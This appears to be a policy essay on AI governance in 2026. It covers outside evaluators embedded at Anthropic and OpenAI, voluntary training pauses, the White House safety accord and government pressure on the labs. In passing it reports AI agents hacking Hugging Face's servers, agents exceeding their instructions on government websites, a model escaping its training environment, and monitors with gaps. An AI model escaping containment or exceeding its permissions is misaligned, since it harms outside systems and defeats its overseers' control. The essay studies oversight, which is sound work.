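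Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face, among others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team had six members, who worked in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic could redact sensitive details but could not veto the publication of the team's conclusions.

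OpenAI announced its own programme with four outside groups on 16 November. METR and Apollo would study model misbehaviour, Transluce would review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models during training. The terms varied considerably between groups.

| Evaluator and lab | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
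| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, tests and internal use | Restrictions on talking to staff and on publishing what they say |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of models from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected tests, for six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
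| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to OpenAI's staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

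In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks it plausibly meets the looser wording of the White House accord.

Transluce's staff may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't tell the public what they find. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, which may still influence the company. The restriction on publication is a particular problem because the Hugging Face attack came mainly from an internal-only model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another one, customers and legislators would not learn of it from its public report.

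### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows what outside investigators can learn with deeper access. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data on staff numbers and computing, and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

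No outsider could have produced that estimate from public information, and NPR reports that it led to calls for new regulation. But readers have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

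When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, the head of Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because publishing the details of faster research could make the race worse. But the same details would help its competitors win customers, so a purely selfish company would hide them too. Some people would avoid this problem by making most frontier research public, though the labs would find that much harder to accept than a visiting evaluator.

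### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October, between Altman's promise and the launch of the programme, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

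The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and argued that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator badly needs to know. Outsiders can't judge whether that happened without learning what information the three handled, which OpenAI presumably considers confidential. But staff could become more cautious without knowing which account is right. The Hugging Face investigators had relied on OpenAI researchers who spoke freely, and employees, as Von Arx put it, "tell you what you're missing".

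OpenAI's new programme gives it more control over these conversations. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the arrangement.

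California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to address it. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The Act's list of recipients does not include journalists or private evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who confides in an embedded evaluator takes a greater risk than one who writes to the attorney general.

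### Whether an investigator could have stopped the attack

METR's Frontier Risk Report appeared about seven weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face, but METR had no power to make OpenAI change its tests. Wijk and colleagues arrived after the attack was over, so they could only explain it and perhaps help prevent another.

An evaluator already inside OpenAI in June might have done more. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because the company improved its monitors after studying the incident, but an evaluator could have helped without predicting the attack. Asking whether the monitors covered every internal test, as Apollo recommends, could have revealed that some were not covered, and OpenAI could then have closed the gap with little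 effort.

Persuading OpenAI to stop the tests would have been harder. Its own staff had seen agents break the rules in May, but that did not lead the company to halt the tests. An outside evaluator could have met the same confusion and would have had less authority to insist. Under the November terms, Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but it cannot halt a training run or stop OpenAI from restarting one. It would need a regulator's backing to do either, as the nuclear operators' safety institute did.

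## The calls to slow down in September 2026, and what the labs did

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended or delayed some of their training at least twice, although no law required it. Complaints about GPT-4o and Grok had changed products already in use, whereas these pauses affected models still in development, so the pauses are the best recent evidence on whether pressure can slow research itself. Lab employees and chief executives were publicly calling for slower progress at the time, but that alone doesn't show that the calls caused the pauses.

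### Who called for a slowdown

The Next Web reports that Anthropic had already urged the frontier labs to slow down together in a paper published on 5 June, four days after it filed confidentially to go public. The company did not offer to pause alone, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark.

In late July, after the Hugging Face attack, employees of the frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on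 the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for a coordinated slowdown and were not asking anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore endorse the letter without changing their plans. Both did so within hours, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

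Jacob Coxon, 27, went much further on 8 September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that he left the industry, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

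Four days later Amodei published his first essay on pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was increasingly helping build its successors. His second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned with human intentions, could take over the internet.

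He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers far more to learn from, and he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

In the essay, Anthropic committed only to admitting embedded evaluators. Amodei wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. He also wanted governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. He stressed that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so nothing in the plan required Anthropic to stop a training run that month.

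Altman had already discussed a voluntary safety pause with his staff, to be coordinated with rival labs, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that after Amodei's essay, Altman publicly backed pacing and acknowledged that putting more effort into safety would have a cost. Altman too said that pacing did not mean stopping, Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Elon Musk also called for slower development that week.

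### What the labs changed

| Date in 2026 | What people said | What the labs did |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic urges labs to slow down together. | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5. |
| July and August | Lab employees publish their letter. Altman says developers may need to slow down voluntarily. | OpenAI and Anthropic suspend parts of their training after incidents with their agents. |
| 8 to 16 September | Coxon resigns. Amodei, Altman and Musk call for slower development. | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators. OpenAI puts off going public. |
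| Late September | President Trump says the US will not be "putting on brakes". | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models. |
| 30 November | Amodei and OpenAI publish proposals for rules and standards. | Anthropic announces a training delay and other limits. |

The summer pauses were partial. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that after three incidents involving its agents, it had stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused the riskier parts of those models' reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by 1 September, but that some risky exercises still awaited manual review or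 better monitoring.

OpenAI stopped training again in late September. On September 25 it disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), it announced the pause within hours. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. The pause did restrict research, but OpenAI alone decided when it was confident enough to lift it.

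OpenAI also said it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety work. The delay probably had a financial cost, since it postponed a chance to raise money from the public. It didn't slow any research by itself, although a company without public shareholders may find a long pause easier to defend.

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced a comparable pause, although senior people at Google and Meta signed the letter and Musk spoke in favour of slowing down. The three companies may have slowed some work privately, but outsiders can't reward a pause they don't know about. Amodei had urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, but the two labs that visibly paused had both had recent incidents of their own.

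Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Anthropic's next delay was less clearly meant to fix a problem. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and it would wait longer if the work fell short. Smaller-scale research continued. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused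 the delay.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This limits internal deployment, which customers and journalists can hardly influence by their usual means.

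Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Researchers are scarce and among a lab's most valuable resources, so moving them may be a larger sacrifice than delaying the release.

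Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or that stronger security made the company a safer investment. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which, but it suggests that shareholders will tolerate a modest delay.

Critics thought Anthropic had offered far too little. In an earlier post, the mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the labs to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He thinks the driver has to stop. Amodei would reply that slowing down gives researchers time to find out where the danger lies, and he continues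 to call a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How much time the measures gain

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how much each measure would delay dangerous AI. It used a computer model of "takeoff", the period in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. The six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the group's results, which Lifland (2026) reported on 1 December in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Dewi Gould and J Bostock separately used the group's model to study waiting periods.

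| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* |
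| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

On these figures, each week of delayed pretraining gains less than about half a day, probably mainly because the estimate assumes research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and running experiments during the six weeks, then use what they learn in the delayed run.

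A waiting period directly interferes with that process, because a new model can't immediately help build the next one. The wait applies again after each new model, so the delays can add up to more than 14 days. The effect is still limited because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers can keep using the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one.

All these figures are uncertain. Lifland describes the group's waiting-period estimates as medians from wide ranges, and thinks the 2-to-3-day figure is slightly too low. The estimates for the 14-day wait depend on Anthropic keeping it up throughout takeoff, although the company has promised only an experiment. For the 60- to 90-day wait, the group assumed, generously by its own account, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Assuming that AI will contribute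 less to its own development would also change the results.

The estimates count days of delay, but they don't measure the work done in that time. If the staff Anthropic has reassigned make its weights much harder to steal, or find a flaw in how it trains its models, the six weeks could be more valuable than the estimate suggests. But that benefit would come from better safety work, and Anthropic could have reassigned the same people without a delay. None of the estimates comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain in September, and Gould and Bostock say directly that his current proposals would not gain that much time.

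Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the low estimate, because a company can lose customers by releasing a product late even if the world reaches dangerous capabilities at almost the same time. The size of a lab's sacrifice is therefore a poor guide to how much it has slowed the danger, and critics who reward sacrifice may get expensive delays that do little to delay dangerous capabilities.

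### Why the labs slowed down

The labs' own evidence best explains OpenAI's pauses. The summer pause followed the breach of OpenAI's own network. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's incident report attributes the September pause to a separate cause, the escape of an internal research model from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

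Public pressure may have affected when OpenAI announced its September pause. It did so five days after the escape, the same day it admitted its agents' behaviour on government websites. It may have needed those days to find and understand the escape, or it may have acted sooner because it expected bad publicity. Nobody outside the company can tell which, but without the escape OpenAI might not have paused at all.

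Incidents and pressure are difficult to separate because incidents produce pressure. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that pressure on the industry had mounted as models appeared to evade human instructions. A lab that pauses after such an incident could be responding to the fault, the outcry about it, or both.

Some people in the industry credited the staff letter with the summer pauses. Roon, a popular commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story". He then urged the labs to act before losing control of anything next time, which implies that the incidents had also mattered. The letter isn't a clear case of employees forcing their employers to act, because the signatories hadn't asked for an immediate pause and some of them ran the companies.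 Anthropic had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the letter.

Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's September essay. His resignation may have affected the essay's timing or tone, but it probably didn't cause Anthropic to take up the subject, because the company had already written, around 1 September, that it would say more "in the coming weeks" about its contribution to pacing. The only firm commitment in the essay was to admit evaluators.

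Commercial interest may have made a slowdown easier for OpenAI to consider. In the week Altman raised the idea with staff, demand for the company's Astra model had left it so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A lab in that position loses less by training less, because it can use some of the chips to serve paying customers, so G is smaller in the formula for a lab's decision. Nothing shows that OpenAI paused for this reason, but a pause during a shortage is weaker evidence of restraint than one when computing power is plentiful.

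Each lab would give up even less in a coordinated slowdown. Amodei wrote that it would let the labs do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This helps explain why so many executives supported pacing in principle while so few acted alone. It also means that their enthusiasm for a joint slowdown is weak evidence of what they would give up without one.

Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for restraint that was not forced by an emergency. If Amodei is right, no incident caused the delay, but Anthropic's own evidence may have. He said the company's security and alignment did not meet the standard it wanted for the next generation of models. Earlier that month, Anthropic had also said it had met its threshold for automated research.

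Rumours of another motive spread just before the announcement. According to Nolan, people were saying that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, though some experts thought the talk was overblown. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. The statement doesn't contradict Amodei, because a discovery isn't a security incident, and no evidence shows that the discovery caused the delay.

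Public criticism probably also influenced the November measures. Prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months. On 19 November, the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Eleven days later, the company offered a 14-day wait. This addresses the same danger, but the protesters had asked for much more, and Anthropic chose how much to concede.

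The labs may plausibly have acted in November because they expected a law, but that is a weak explanation for OpenAI's pause in September. Trump was then telling reporters that the US would not slow down, so the company had little reason to fear an imminent federal limit. By the end of November, Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) connected the coming shift of power with growing calls for restrictions on AI. Amodei described Anthropic's measures as "first steps towards voluntarily following" the legislation he was proposing. The measures could help persuade Congress that such rules are workable, and they also give Anthropic some influence over what the rules require.

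Amodei suggested that a law should make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic promised to wait only 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long. The gap may partly reflect caution about a new idea, but competition is the more obvious explanation.

### The race to the top

Amodei's case for voluntary action rests on the Race to the Top, which works partly through competition for recruits. Other labs can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help outsiders oversee the whole industry. Amodei insists that the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He concedes that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field. In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for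 a company that isn't in the lead.

Mowshowitz uses this last concession to argue against him. If Anthropic can raise standards from second place, it has less reason to push the frontier forward, and pushing it encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz also thinks the strategy makes sense only if careful engineering and moderate caution can make AI safe enough. He grants that safeguards handle most of the problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards far too low.

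Amodei and Lifland's group disagree most about how hard it will be to align superintelligent AI. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland and his colleagues doubt that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align it, and think a very small risk would require many years of slowdown. No American lab has a lead that long over its Chinese competitors, so they believe international agreement is probably necessary. If they are right, even a very successful Race to the Top would fall well short of making AI safe.

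Events that autumn give Amodei's argument some support. Altman called Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea" within days, and OpenAI followed with its own, more limited programme, although no law required either company to do this.

Training delays have not spread in the same way. OpenAI's two pauses followed its own incidents, and by 5 December no rival seems to have copied Anthropic's six-week delay, though Anthropic had announced it only five days earlier. On the day of that announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Admitting evaluators takes a lab little time and can help it recruit staff, whereas a lab that copies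 a rival's training delay gives up the chance to catch up or pull ahead while the rival waits.

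## Government pressure without a law

While the labs were deciding how far to slow down in the autumn of 2026, the US government was also trying to influence them, mostly without legislation. In September the White House persuaded six companies to sign a safety pledge. In early December news broke that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their research. The Pentagon, meanwhile, was in court defending its decision to label Anthropic a security risk, which it had made after the company asked for limits on how the military could use its models. None of these efforts relied on a statute that limits AI research, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions.

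### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the accord on 29 September, after a lunch at the White House. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Many reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

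Reports also differ on who signed. Some say all six signatories were chief executives, but Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists only five chief executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company. Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed.

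The accord describes four layers of control. First, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, and ensure that the models don't hack into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

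The accord covers training as well as release, so at least on paper it applies to the stage that outsiders find hardest to watch. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the clause on hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had gone beyond their test environments.

But the accord sets no deadline or penalty and puts nobody in charge of enforcement. It also names no danger that would oblige a company to stop. A lab could satisfy all four layers without ever delaying a model, as long as it fixed the problems it found to its own board's satisfaction.

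Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump defended self-policing by saying that AI models are very complex and hard for outsiders to "get into". He has a point, since even the investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed an AI model to read most of the evidence. But the accord's third layer depends on outsiders being able to do this work. Trump also said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which would normally act against a company for misleading its customers about a promise.

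Signing required little of the companies. Deutscher reports that they had already adopted several of the practices. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer, an internal team, might have made them listen if it had real authority. The accord calls for companies to "empower" such a team but lets each company decide how much power it gets.

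### The bill that one senator stopped

Earlier that day Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, tried to pass a much stricter bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the main terms of the bill.

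| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | The companies meet regularly to develop them | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department sets them |
| Outside examination | An auditor or evaluator works with the company | The board gets access to new models at least 45 days before release |
| Incidents | Internal teams and auditors report to a committee of the company's board | Developers must report within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is under imminent threat |
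| Force | "Morally binding" | Enforceable by the board |

The bill's enforceable standards would have been a binding limit, although early access isn't the same as prior approval. A rule about access before release might not have covered the internal-only model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The incident-reporting rule might have made the most difference. If the warning that OpenAI missed in late May counted as a safety incident, the company would have had to report it by about late June, roughly two weeks before agents took control of Hugging Face's servers. The board might still have missed the warning's importance, as OpenAI did.

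Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing number of differing state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily during a race with China. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

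The bill faced obstacles besides Cruz. It didn't yet have a number, and all 100 senators were always unlikely to let it through. It would then have needed the House of Representatives, whose speaker, Mike Johnson, had just declined to commit to any legislation, and the signature of a president who opposed new rules. Not every Republican agreed with Cruz. Josh Hawley of Missouri argued in *The Washington Post* that day for mandatory testing before release, on national security grounds.

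### How people received the accord

Two weeks later, Londono gave the accord a qualified welcome for the Cato Institute, and thought it was a step towards a standard for self-regulation. The signatories and the White House disagreed about what it would lead to. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read this as a declaration of mission accomplished.

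The text allows either reading. It says only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If legislators share Sacks's view, the accord could delay a law. The risk that Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found in industry-wide programmes applies here because the accord includes most of the leading American labs.

Critics doubted that the companies would put safety ahead of money. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether firms "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at their shareholders' expense. The record is mixed, since OpenAI had put off its listing but Anthropic went ahead with its own. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between labs could reduce the risks.

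A commercial auditor raised a more practical objection in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which calls for rules on the auditors themselves because careless auditors can undercut careful ones. That seems right, since the accord lets a lab choose its own examiner, and a lab that dislikes hard questions can hire a different one. Deutscher mentions a standard for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with advice from AI companies and their corporate customers, but the accord doesn't require the signatories to use it or any other.

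Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken the clearest steps that fit the accord, by admitting outside evaluators. Transluce's reports to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also resemble the fourth layer. But Amodei and Altman had both promised evaluators before the accord existed, so it can't have contributed much to these steps, though it may have made the promises harder to abandon. Google, Meta and xAI would be a better test of the accord's influence, because they had made no such promise in September.

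The government has also acted, but it hasn't given anyone the job of checking on the signatories. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026).

### A secret framework, and a British one

The accord was the administration's second voluntary arrangement of the year. On 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order for the government to review frontier models before release if their developers agreed. The order called for a framework describing how the reviews would work, which the administration kept confidential.

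In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the White House's AI framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), praised the government's efforts on AI but objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier systems. A month later, the framework was still secret, and two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

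Some secrecy about testing is sensible, since a published list of a model's most dangerous abilities could help criminals. But that doesn't justify keeping the rules for the tests secret. If the public doesn't know what a lab has agreed to, only the officials who run the scheme can put pressure on it when it falls short.

Britain's Dumfries House Principles, which date from December 2026, also have no statute behind them. They are too new to have a record.

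### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government and helps protect the government's own. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the NSA wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

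The labs had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December they published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

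The labs haven't quite refused, since they could still agree to a pause or quietly slow the work. For now they have made the easier concession of keeping the results secret. They lose little by this, because neither company makes its money from breaking codes. They would lose more by stopping the research. It would also be hard to define which research to stop, because a model that is good at mathematics in general may also be good at finding flaws in encryption.

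Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, a pause by two American companies would do little to stop others from finding the same weaknesses, and defenders would lose time they could spend on replacements.

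Goldwasser's argument resembles the one Anthropic made when it dropped its promise to pause training, and it has the same limitation. A rival may well repeat a discovery eventually, but a delay of even a few months could help if banks and governments used it to change their systems. The argument is therefore more convincing against a long halt than against a short one with a plan for repairs. It is also not a reason against keeping the details of an attack secret in the meantime, which the labs say they are doing.

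The NSA has a conflict of interest in judging how long a pause should last. It breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about and has reasons to prefer secrecy that are unrelated to public safety. The labs also volunteered their findings, and if this leads to pressure to hand control of the research to an intelligence agency, they may disclose less next time.

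### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon pushed Anthropic in the opposite direction. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence work.

Anthropic challenged this in court, with conflicting results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026)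 reports that the company made this request on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The security argument has some basis, because an army that relies on a model has good reason to worry if the supplier can change how the model behaves, especially if the supplier objects to some of the army's plans. But the government could have addressed that worry by buying from another supplier. Four days after the ruling, Trump and Amodei both signed an accord calling for companies to keep close control over how their models behave.

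The designation has legal force, but it makes Anthropic's conditions more expensive to keep rather than ordering the company to drop them. Anthropic has been able to bear the cost so far, since its stock market listing succeeded while the ruling stood. A smaller lab that depended on defence contracts might have given in. Other labs, having seen what happened, may decide not to ask for similar assurances.

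In the California court's view, officials punished a lab here for limiting the use of its own technology, whereas supporters of public pressure usually expect it to make labs more careful.

### Why companies listen

The government can cost a lab money without passing a law because it is a very large customer. It can cancel a contract or favour a competitor, and its suspicion of a product may put off its many private contractors. This pressure is strongest on companies that sell a lot to the state and weaker on a lab whose money comes mainly from businesses and investors.

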